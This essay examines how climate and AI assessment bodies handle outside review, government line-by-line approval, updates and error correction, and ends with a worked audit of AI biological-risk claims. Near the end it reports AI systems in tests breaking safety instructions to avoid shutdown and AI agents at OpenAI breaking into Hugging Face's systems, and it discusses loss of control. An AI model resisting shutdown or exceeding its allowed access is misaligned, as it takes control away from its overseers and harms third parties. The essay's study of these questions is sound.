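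Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments commented most on passages that touched their national interests. These interests included oil dependence, vulnerability to climate change and beef consumption. A comment from an interested party can still be correct, but report authors should check whether anyone without that interest has raised the same point.

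### Company reviewers and the AI reports

Some reviewers of the International AI Safety Report are interested parties. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also list 30 organisations under "civil society", including NASSCOM, India's technology trade association. Five of the 30 employ people who worked on the report: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute. Employees of the same organisation can disagree, but a reader might assume that all 30 organisations were outside the project.

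Letting companies comment makes sense because they know which published test results are out of date and whether the report describes their safeguards correctly. The writers are also free to ignore their comments.

Readers cannot see what the companies asked for. Bengio and colleagues name the reviewers but say nothing about publishing the comments or the answers. Suppose "developers have not shown that this safeguard works" in a draft became "evidence on this safeguard is still emerging" in the final version. A company may have asked for the change, a university researcher may have supplied a new study, or an editor may have preferred the second version. In the IPCC's case, anyone could look this up. Bengio and colleagues also list companies only by name, so nobody can tell whether a company's comments came from a safety researcher or the legal department.

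The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a section naming the panel's donors and secretariat. The table of contents lists no such section for outside reviewers, and the opening statement about responsibility for the text does not mention any. If the panel did ask outsiders to comment on the draft, readers have no easy way to find out.

The members had only three months to write and would have struggled to fit in a review, but some of the wording suggests they needed one. An outside reader might have caught the "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, which was presumably meant to be "unanimous". The executive summary also says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". This looks like a garbled version of a finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job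 titles that did not exist in 1940. Autor was an informal reviewer of the 2026 safety report and could easily have corrected the sentence.

### Rules for an annual AI report

An AI body first has to decide whether authors should know who wrote each comment. IPCC authors do, and *Peer Review* suggests that chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists. Some reviewers with no scientific affiliation found significant errors, and they would have had a better chance of a fair hearing if their comments had been anonymous. Anonymity can also make reviewers franker, which is why the White House budget office (OMB) lets US agencies keep reviewers' names secret under its peer review rules. Frankness matters in AI because a professor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays for the laboratory's computing.

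Permanent anonymity would also protect a company that wants a finding softened. Palutikof and colleagues mention a compromise in which authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and the body publishes the names at the end. An AI body could adopt this but allow individuals, though not companies or governments, to ask the secretariat to withhold their names if they had a good reason.

If the comments were published, companies would probably have lawyers check them, and a developer would be less likely to volunteer that its model had failed a test. The loss would be modest, because the writers could not cite unpublished results anyway. But publication would discourage requests that a company would be embarrassed to make openly, and would give the next panel a record of what reviewers had challenged.

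The hardest choice is what authors must do with a comment. Authors who only have to answer can dismiss a good objection with a single word, but requiring them to satisfy someone else gives that person a veto. In 1985 such a veto left the public with neither the committee's view nor the reviewers'. The InterAcademy Council chose the stricter rule for its own reports and appointed two monitors to judge a panel's written answers before publication. The UN panel would find it hard to do the same unless its members gave up the full discretion they now have over its text.

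The panel could instead require answers to reviewers' comments and publish any objections that remain. Its next report isn't due until May 2027, so it could set aside three weeks for a review by about 30 people who have not written for the panel or the safety report. If each sent 40 comments, the average for the IPCC's physical-science report, the panel would receive 1,200, or 30 per member. At ten minutes per comment, each member would have five hours' work.

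Two review editors from outside the panel would choose the most serious comments, perhaps 20 in all, and the members would answer those in full. The review editors should also pass on any comment that points out a contradiction or cites a study against the draft, however minor the passage. Otherwise, a comment like Saltz's, on a case study deep in a chapter, might be left out. If a reviewer still objected after reading the answer and the review editors thought the objection reasonable, the panel would print the objection in a few lines beside the finding, with its own reply. Under this rule, the 1985 report could have appeared on time with the committee's allowances for vitamins A and C and the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them.

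## Deciding whether governments approve the text

In the last week of an IPCC assessment, government delegates meet the authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and they can remove sentences that reviewers could only object to. Defenders of this procedure argue that governments cannot easily disown findings they have accepted. Critics reply that governments use it to delete findings they dislike. The UN General Assembly gave governments no such power over the text when it created its panel on AI.

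### How an approval session runs

Line-by-line approval at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took shape in 1990, according to Hannah Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*. John Houghton, who co-chaired the physical-science group, brought a 40-page draft to the meeting, although colleagues had objected that governments would not approve anything that long. Delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. Houghton's draft became the first technical summary, a longer type of summary that governments do not edit. The report's executive summary became the Summary for Policymakers. Governments later wrote line-by-line approval into the rules.

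A session usually takes about a week. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher who helped write the 2014 report on cutting emissions, described one in The Philosophers' Magazine. The draft appears on a screen sentence by sentence. The chair invites comments, delegates propose changes, and the authors consider whether the full report supports them. Once nobody objects, the chair brings down a gavel, the sentence turns green, and the meeting moves on.

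De Pryck, a social scientist who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, writes in *Governmental Approval* that disputes go to smaller groups. If a few delegations object, they gather with the authors at the back of the room in a "huddle". If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal meeting in another room. One delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country run it and must stay neutral. Any wording the group agrees on goes back to the plenary. Delegates who still disagree may record their objection in a footnote, but they generally prefer to record it in the minutes because they don't want the summary to name their country. As a last resort, the delegates delete the passage.

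Authors can refuse unsupported wording, but they cannot keep a well-supported sentence that a delegation rejects. Governments can therefore make a summary incomplete much more easily than they can make it false. If each of 100 delegations independently had a 1 per cent chance of insisting on a deletion, a sentence would survive only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real delegations are more restrained and often act in blocs, but one or two determined governments are enough to remove a sentence.

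Approval does not cover the chapters or the technical summary, so anything that governments delete remains there, but few people look for it. Hughes reports that authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a whole chapter.

### Berlin, April 2014

The working group on cutting emissions met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014, with delegates from 107 governments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Many governments were already preparing for the Paris climate conference of 2015. Broome thought delegates treated the summary as a legal document because their opponents might quote it in the negotiations.

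Figures in the draft sorted countries into four World Bank income groups. They showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen sharply in the previous decade. The authors defended the grouping on scientific grounds, saying that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed and that using four groups kept the differences within each group small.

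Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected to the figures, according to David Victor, who helped write the report (Howard, 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*). The objectors feared that the figures would weaken their position in the treaty talks and draw attention away from the emissions that rich countries had accumulated over more than a century.

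They also had a reasonable scientific objection, that sorting countries by their income at one date biases the result. Suppose two countries are equally poor in 2000 and each emits 100 units. By 2010 one has grown richer and emits 200, while the other still emits 100. If the countries are sorted by their 2010 income, emissions have doubled in the "middle-income" group and stayed the same in the "low-income" group. If they are sorted by their 2000 income, both are in one group, whose emissions have risen by half. Sorting by 2010 income makes rapid emissions growth look like a property of middle-income countries, when the country is in that group partly because its income grew. The authors could have addressed this by printing both versions or adding a note.

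The contact group met over three days. Some countries wanted to divide the world into developed and developing countries or into five regions. The authors replied that either division would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low. On the last day the authors offered to keep roughly the same four groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote on method, and this offer also failed. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the working group's three co-chairs, reported the deadlock to the plenary, which agreed to delete three figures and part of a fourth. The related text was also deleted, after delegates could not agree even on the words "developed countries" and "developing countries".

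The authors then asked to keep the references to the chapters that contained the deleted material. Saudi Arabia, China, India and others objected. The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection to the deletion and listing the missing figures. Broome thought this "a lovely idea", but it was not adopted. The delegates deleted the references too, after four in the morning. A reader of the summary therefore cannot tell that anything is missing or where to find it.

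The deletions also removed a figure that would have helped the objectors. It compared the emissions produced inside each group of countries with the emissions caused by what its people consume. Rich countries' emissions are generally higher on the second measure because they import so many goods made abroad.

The deletion also makes editions harder to compare. The 2007 and 2022 summaries include a figure on emissions by region, but the 2014 summary does not. Someone reading only the summaries might think scientists lacked the data in 2014.

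### The section on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, led the chapter on international cooperation with Zou Ji. According to Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, the plenary reached their section at about ten on Friday night, and the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The delegates removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, almost 75 per cent of the text. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to remove an example. Stavins wrote that nearly all the delegates in the group behaved this way, whereas the quarrel over income groups was the work of one bloc.

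Several of the government delegates, perhaps most, said they were also negotiators in the UN climate talks. The IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of agreements they had negotiated. The result is visible in one surviving passage of the approved summary, which states that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, "offers lessons" about participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness, but not what the lessons are.

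Delegates also changed the wording of individual sentences. The authors had written that ending fossil fuel subsidies everywhere could bring "significant" cuts in emissions by mid-century, at a net benefit to society. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela wanted the sentence deleted. The delegates kept it but removed "significant", the claim of a net benefit, and a footnote that gave the size of the cuts. The authors supported dropping the footnote because the numbers were not very high.

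Broome's section, on ethics, fared better. He and his colleagues spent three and a half days on one page, while delegates photographed the screen and took instructions from their capitals by phone. When one delegate hinted that his country might delete the whole section, Broome and his colleagues pointed out that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press whatever they liked. The delegates calmed down and approved the section with applause.

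Authors can therefore resist governments by withdrawing their names as well as by refusing bad wording. In the 1990s, some authors dissociated themselves from a summary after governments changed a passage on how economists value human lives in different countries. Broome thinks a joint threat to withdraw might have saved the income figures, but it was half past four in the morning, and the authors were scattered around the hall, some barely awake.

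### The authors' verdicts

Stavins wrote to the three co-chairs on 17 April and published his letter about a week later. He blamed the structure of the process rather than any individual delegate, and he doubted that it could ever produce a sound and complete text on international cooperation. He wanted the IPCC to direct the public to the technical summary and the chapters instead.

In a letter, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), the co-chairs answered that the summary was scientifically credible because the approved text "has also been agreed upon by the authors". They added that the longer documents still contained everything governments had removed. The letter is accurate, but at one in the morning the authors had to accept what was left or lose the whole section. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the remaining sentences were true,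 but not that the summary was balanced.

In July *Science* published three articles by some of the report's authors. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi printed the deleted material and complained that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists considered robust (quoted in Pidcock 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*). Victor wanted a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. He advised people who wanted frank treatment of controversial subjects to look to national assessments.

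Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They called complaints of government overreach misleadingly simple and argued that approval distinguishes the IPCC's reports from other technical reports. They proposed more and earlier discussion between scientists and officials.

Edenhofer wrote the third article with Jan Minx, who ran the group's support unit. Edenhofer said no when asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He thought the harder problem was that any evaluation of policy mixes facts with values, and that the IPCC would become less relevant to policy if it could not find a way to present such evaluations in approved summaries.

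Victor and Dubash disagreed about whether earlier talks would have prevented the clash. Victor told Howard that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts contained any hint of it. This counts against Dubash's remedy of earlier talks, since governments mostly did not raise the problem when they could have done so in writing. They might have raised it in conversation, but they had little reason to make concessions before the last night, when a veto gave them the most leverage.

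Stavins and Edenhofer later wrote *Reforming the IPCC's Assessment of Climate Change Economics* with three other economists (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016). They worried that the process was putting off the best-qualified people in their field, and proposed better contact between governments and academics.

### Comparing drafts with approved texts

Berlin was an unusually bitter session. For a broader picture, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of eight summaries. Every summary grew:

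| Summary | Fourth report (2007) | Fifth report (2013–14) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science | +25% | +20% |
| Impacts | +17% | +25% |
| Cutting emissions | +53% | +27% |
| Synthesis | +31% | +35% |

The Berlin summary, on cutting emissions, grew by 27 per cent even though it lost three figures. Length is therefore a poor guide to candor, because added examples and qualifications can take up more words than a deleted finding did. The section on international cooperation shrank by 66 per cent, from 677 words to 233. Stavins reports a larger fall, probably because he started from a later draft.

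Mach and colleagues also found that a 156-word box in the draft summary of the 2014 synthesis report was missing from the approved version. The box covered Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. De Pryck, who studied this session using ethnographic methods, describes such sessions as involving a lot of arguing, a great deal of compromising and some bargaining, with a few countries doing most of the talking.

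She also reports that most government comments make a summary clearer, and some give the authors a needed "reality check". In Berlin, for example, the authors had listed the shares of four sectors in the growth of emissions, and India's delegate noticed that they did not add up to 100 per cent (they came to 91). The authors explained that they had left out farming and forestry because the data were too uncertain. In the same discussion, delegates agreed to add definitions of "direct" and "indirect" emissions to the glossary.

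The most detailed evidence on clarity concerns the 2014 summary on climate impacts. Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions between the draft and the final text and classified each by one or two purposes. The summary's authors made 598 of them, about two-thirds, before the session began, mostly in response to governments' written comments. They made about three-quarters of the clarity revisions at that stage. In the session, delegates and authors focused more on policy relevance and on making lists of examples complete. A standard measure of reading ease improved in four of the eight summaries.

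Mach and colleagues worked on the impacts report, so they were judging the purposes of their own revisions. Field, who co-chaired it, called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* and praised it as a chance for scientists to "road test" their explanations. Judging by his team's numbers, much of the benefit seems to come from written comments, which a body can collect without giving anyone a veto. But if no approval session followed, governments might comment less carefully and authors might take less notice of the comments.

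Comparing drafts also misses what the authors never wrote. According to De Pryck, they check beforehand that no statement crosses a government's "red line", which can lead to self-censorship. The 677 words on international cooperation may already have been a cautious version.

### Do governments stand by what they approve?

Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". There is some evidence for this. In its 2024 opinion on states' duties over climate change, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that none of the participants, who included many governments, had challenged the authority of the IPCC's reports.

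Governments can still distance themselves from a text they have approved. When the IPCC approved its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision that would have "welcomed" the report, although all four could have blocked sentences in its summary a few weeks earlier. Approval probably made it awkward for them to attack particular findings, but it didn't stop them from resisting the report's use.

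Findings that governments never approved line by line have also been influential. A box in one chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions suggested how developed and developing countries might share the cuts. Hughes describes how the box shaped that year's climate negotiations in Bali, although governments finally rejected its approach. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the box's range for developed countries, a cut of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, when it upheld an order for the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent.

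The scientific assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are even better evidence that governments will act on an assessment they have not edited. Governments do not approve these assessments line by line, but they have repeatedly tightened the treaty after receiving them. Ozone was an easier problem, though, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

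Approval also helps institutional memory, because delegates can cite wording that governments accepted before. When governments approved the sixth cycle's synthesis report in March 2023, Saudi Arabia wanted to delete "adverse" from a reference to the adverse impacts of climate change. Denmark and Chile pointed out that governments had already approved the word, and it stayed, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. This use of precedent presumably also makes it harder for authors to strengthen old wording.

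Approval also gives developing countries a say that they lack earlier in the process. Hughes found that 34 per cent of the people who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth cycles were from the United States, Germany and Britain. A government that thinks these authors have framed a problem from a rich country's point of view has its best chance to object in the approval session. Some governments did this in Berlin, but they ended up removing the information instead of reframing it.

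### When governments cannot agree

Because the IPCC needs consensus for almost everything, a few governments can also delay its reports. The second "global stocktake", a review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement that takes place every five years, ends in 2028. Some governments want the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh cycle in time for it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute. Others, including China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want a longer timetable, arguing that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports.

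By April 2026 governments had failed at five successive sessions to settle the dates for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7). Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that most countries, including the least developed and small island states, supported the earlier dates, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot decide the matter. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that one former author called the delay a tactic to play down climate science. In Lima in October 2025, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly lamented that governments had been debating "pronouns and footnotes" while a hurricane swept through the Caribbean.

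The concern about capacity has some basis, whatever the motives of those who raise it. Carbon Brief reported that the Hangzhou session of February 2025 overran by more than 30 hours and that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. When that happens, the consensus may include only the governments that could afford to change their delegates' flights. The approval session of March 2023 also overran, and Quartz described delegates who had been working for 72 hours straight. Such hours are harder for a country that sends a single scientist than for one that sends ten delegates, who can work in shifts.

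The UN Environment Programme had a worse failure with its *Global Environment Outlook*, a broad assessment of the state of the planet. Governments agreed on a summary of the sixth edition in 2019. They met in Nairobi in October 2025 to approve the summary of the seventh, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, but could not agree. In December the programme published the full report without an approved summary.

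Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and had once chaired the IPCC, told the BBC that the United States and other countries had hijacked the process. He said American officials had joined only at the end, by teleconference, to say they could not agree with most of the report, including the parts on fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies.

This was a setback, because most officials will not read a report of that length. But in one respect readers were better off than after Berlin. They had the authors' full findings and could see that governments had refused to approve a summary, whereas the Berlin summary looks complete.

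An annual AI report would have much less time for such disputes. According to Broome, a group of authors spent about eight months writing the two summaries before the Berlin session. That is more than twice as long as the UN panel had for its entire first report.

### Reports that governments cannot edit

The National Academies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel do not let governments or sponsors control the final wording. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if scientists work in complete isolation from governments.

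People often fear that a government that cannot edit a report will stop supporting it. An Academies sponsor can withdraw its money, as the US Interior Department did with the coal-mining study. The Commerce Department represented the United States on the advisory panel for the first International AI Safety Report in 2025, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States on the panel. Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The department did not answer the magazine's questions, so it is not publicly known whether it objected to the content.

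A veto over the AI Safety Report would probably not have kept the United States involved, because the Trump administration was leaving international bodies of many kinds. The United States could block any sentence in an IPCC summary, yet it pulled out of the Hangzhou session days before it began, as reported in CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

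China, India and the European Union take part in the advisory panel without a veto. The American absence is still a drawback, because a report without US support may have less influence on the government best placed to regulate the leading AI companies. The writers still have contact with those companies, several of which reviewed the 2026 edition.

### Amendment by a two-thirds vote

While governments were still negotiating over the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a middle course in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under this Oxford plan, which would also have kept people with industry ties off the main committee, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. The experts would write the annual report, and the council could change their text only by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. Any member state could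 add a footnote of dissent. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and could fall back on a two-thirds vote.

Morse and colleagues acknowledged that this differs from the IPCC's rule. They argued that an annual AI report has to appear on time and that governments should intervene only on matters of broad concern. The table applies three rules to the Berlin dispute, assuming that all 107 delegations vote:

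| Rule | What it takes to delete the income figures | Can governments add a claim that the authors reject? |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as at the IPCC | One government that refuses to give way | No |
| Two-thirds vote on each amendment | 72 governments | Yes |
| No government approval | A decision by the authors | No |

The two-thirds rule would very likely have kept the figures in. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that 27 of the 40 council members could overrule the experts and publish something the experts believe is wrong.

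Such a majority is possible. The bloc of developing countries at the UN has 134 of the 193 member states, about 69 per cent. With the same share of the council, it would hold 28 seats, one more than needed. It seldom votes together on such matters, and in Berlin two of its members, Saint Lucia and Madagascar, were among the countries that expressed concern about the deletions. Morse and colleagues would also spread some seats evenly across regions and routinely include leading AI countries. Even so, an unwelcome finding on a subject such as AI and state surveillance could unite rich and poor governments against the experts. Fourteen council members could also withhold approval from the whole report.

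Both problems have simple remedies. The council could keep the IPCC's rule that no wording goes in without the authors' consent, and the report could appear on a fixed date whether or not the council had approved it. The council's main remaining power would then be the footnote of dissent. The footnote is the most useful part of the plan because a government has to sign its objection and the finding stays in the report. In Berlin, a note that Saudi Arabia objected to grouping countries by income could have appeared beside the figures. IPCC delegates dislike being named this way, which is a good reason to require it.

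The UN panel could get most of this benefit under its present mandate by publishing signed replies from governments. Any government could send up to 300 words on a particular finding within a month of the report's release. The secretariat would post the replies beside the report, and the next edition would answer those that cited evidence. Starting with the May 2027 report would be sensible, because governments that want a say over the text are likely to ask for one when the General Assembly later reviews the panel's terms of reference.

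## Updating, correcting and checking earlier reports

IPCC reports come out every five to seven years, AI100 reports every five, and the reports of the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report about every year. A long interval gives authors time to review drafts and to think. *A New Assessment Cycle*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes the end of a cycle as a time when the people most invested in the organisation re-evaluate it before they agree on the next outline. An annual body has no such pause, because its members must start the next report almost as soon as they finish the last.

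When reports are far apart, their evidence gets old, which is a smaller problem for climate scientists than for AI researchers. The world warms by only about 0.2°C in eight years, whereas by the UN panel's figures, the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete grows three- to eightfold in one year and at least 380-fold in five.

Evidence ages noticeably even in an annual report. If the writers stop adding evidence two months before publication, their newest evidence is two months old when the report comes out and 14 months old when the next edition replaces it, or eight months on average. An update halfway through the year, with the same two-month gap, lowers the average to five months.

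The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was out of date before it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a signed note that described the results and warned that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the tests was out of reach. A dated note like this takes little work and leaves the reviewed text unchanged.

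### Two updates to the safety report

In October 2025 the report's team published the first Key Update, a shorter document on new capabilities and what they meant for selected risks. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year to keep up. The second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published that November, covered safeguards and risk management. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about the first update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised to provide timely evidence while keeping the report's high standards.

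The two updates seem to have had a lighter outside review than the full report. The government-nominated advisory panel gave technical feedback on both, and the team also thanked five outside people for comments on the first and three for comments on the second. The 2026 edition had about 70 individual reviewers, besides the companies and civil society organisations. The Australian government's web pages *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025) also credit four Australian organisations, but all four reviewed the 2026 edition, so the pages may be describing that work.

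All eight outside commenters also appear among the 2026 edition's reviewers, so the updates probably served partly as early drafts. This saves people's time but makes the series harder to follow. In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems could do tasks that take people over two hours, but in February 2026 they gave about half an hour. The figure fell because the October one used a 50 per cent success rate and the February one a stricter standard.

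The 2026 edition lists key developments since January 2025, so people who had read the updates could not tell what was new to them. Each update could end with a list of the sentences in the main report that it replaces, and the next edition could start from that list.

### The UN panel's first thematic brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was slower to react to an event but chose a narrower subject. It released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text that its editors have not finished with. The panel's press release did not mention any outside reviewers. It also printed much of one sentence by a panel member twice, which suggests haste.

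The brief changes the evidence for a finding in the July report, where the panel cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In September Bengio, the panel's co-chair, pointed to "a real system, not a laboratory". He named three conditions that together could make people lose control: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to act on that goal, and nothing around it gets in the way. The 2026 safety report, which he also chaired, lists nearly the same conditions.

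The two documents define loss of control differently, though. The safety report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The brief uses the term when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Agents that attack another company until somebody stops them could meet the brief's definition but probably not the safety report's. Readers who compare September's warning with February's judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control will therefore see a larger change than the incident alone justifies.

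In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had picked this incident over others, and argued that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. That argument looks overstated, because the panel described neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its release. Their question about the choice of incident is harder to answer. Members may issue a brief whenever they think one necessary, so outsiders cannot tell why one incident gets a brief and another does not. The panel could adopt a simple rule of publishing a brief when an event would change one of its main findings, as this incident would have.

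A brief published quickly can also be revised later. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that working groups release special reports as preliminary drafts, then as final versions after consulting the main committee. The panel could similarly invite outside comments on the advance version for a month and list its changes in the final one.

### Correcting mistakes

An update adds new evidence, whereas a correction repairs something that was wrong when the authors wrote it. The IPCC keeps the two apart. Under the protocol that the IPCC (2011) adopted after the glacier error, and amended in 2013, a correction must concern an error of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. The IPCC (2024) repeats in a factsheet that nobody can use the procedure to add later science or reopen a difference of opinion. Without this limit, a government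 that disliked a finding could demand a correction every time a new study appeared.

Anyone can report an error by email, and the IPCC's *Error Protocol* page asks for the chapter, page and line. The secretariat logs the claim and passes it to the working group's current co-chairs, who are responsible for it even if their predecessors oversaw the text. The co-chairs and their Bureau decide whether to pursue it. If the original authors agree that they made a mistake, they normally draft the correction, and the Bureau approves it. Corrections to a Summary for Policymakers also need the governments' approval, though governments may delegate this to the IPCC's executive committee.

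If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to answer. If the group sides with the critic and the authors still object, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three independent experts, who get another two. The deadlines total eight months. If everyone still disagrees, the chair signs and publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the IPCC cannot settle it before the next assessment. This is a good rule for candor because neither side can hide the dispute.

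The log is on a protected website, so outsiders see the published corrections but not the claims that the IPCC rejected. They therefore cannot judge whether it rejects too many. IPBES, the UN's biodiversity panel, routes error reports through its secretariat too, which also accepts complaints about plagiarism and authorship.

The AI bodies have much less in place for correcting their reports. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the safety report's original procedures, gives the chair the final say on wording and lets advisory panel members record differing views in footnotes or an appendix, but it has no procedure for handling errors. The 2025 edition told readers to send questions about its content to the Scientific Lead, a post that the 2026 edition no longer has. Between publication and the report's move to its own website,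 the change log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page records only one change, the addition of translated summaries. Perhaps nobody reported a mistake, but a report of more than 200 pages very probably contains some.

The General Assembly gave the UN panel no rules of procedure, so its members would have to write any rules on errors themselves. They could start with the garbled sentence about new jobs in their July summary. An annual body cannot spend eight months on a claimed error, but it could give the authors two weeks to reply and two outside experts four more, then print the claim as contested if they still disagreed. The panel should publish every claim and its outcome, and keep dated old versions of each report online. A separate list could cover findings that were right when written but are now out of date, and in AI it will probably be much longer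 than the list of claimed errors.

### How an outsider can audit a series

A reader does not need the body's permission to check whether its reports are consistent. Two people with a few days to spare could do it from the published texts:

1. Choose the claims before reading the later report, or it will be tempting to pick those that changed most. Take the headline findings and a random sample from the chapters. If one claim in ten has vanished, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰).
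2. Copy the exact sentences into a table, along with any definition, threshold or confidence label that goes with them.
3. Search the whole of the later report for each claim. If it is missing, look for an explanation, such as the safety report's footnote on its narrower scope. If there is none, classify the change as a *silent omission*.
4. If the claim has changed, check whether the authors used a different test, threshold or definition that affects the result (*method*), cited new studies of the same thing (*evidence*) or described new events or systems (*world*). If none of these applies, the change is one of *wording*. Some changes have more than one cause.
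5. Classify the claims separately, then compare. Publish the cases on which the two of you disagreed, since those are usually the sentences that other readers will misread too.

### A worked example: novices and biological weapons

The table applies this method to one claim, about how much AI helps novices develop biological weapons. It uses the biological risk sections of the two safety reports and the executive summary of the UN panel's July 2026 report.

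| Point | Safety report, January 2025 | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a novice | Typically someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject | No definition, though one passage mentions "little prior knowledge" | "Novice private actors", undefined | Wording |
| Help with planning or acquisition, compared with the internet alone | Faster plans, but not significantly better ones; newest model not tested with novices | Substantial help in one recent study, little or none in earlier ones | Not mentioned | World, evidence and method |
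| Laboratory work by novices | No published tests | An industry group has helped fund a study but not reported results | Not mentioned | None between the safety reports |
| Developers' own judgement | OpenAI raised its biological risk rating because of help to experts | Several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Not mentioned | World |
| Safety details missing from AI's laboratory instructions | A significant concern | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Silent omission |
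| Overall | Practical use to novices "remains uncertain" | "Substantial uncertainty" about the effect on risk | AI "may allow" novices to misuse biotechnology | Wording |

The second row is the most important and the hardest to classify. The new study tested newer models, which is a change in the world, but it was also new evidence. It measured help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, whereas the older studies that Bengio cited compared written plans. Separating these causes would require running the newer test on the 2024 models. The new study came from Anthropic, which makes some of the models at issue.

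The fourth row shows how a change of emphasis can look like a change in the facts. Between 2025 and 2026, the question changed from whether anyone had shown that AI helped novices to whether companies could show that it did not. The companies did add safeguards, but "could not rule out" is compatible with AI helping novices very little.

In 2025 Bengio warned that AI's laboratory instructions often left out essential safety information, and that evaluators disagreed about who counted as a novice. The 2026 section omits both warnings without explanation. Newer models may have fixed the first problem, but readers have to guess whether they did. Without the warnings, readers also have less reason to doubt the evidence.

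Sentences within one edition are also worth comparing. In the 2026 section, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence that AI gives real-world help as "mixed". A page or two later, they write that studies and benchmarks suggest AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. Both statements are defensible, but a journalist could leave readers with very different impressions depending on which one they quoted.

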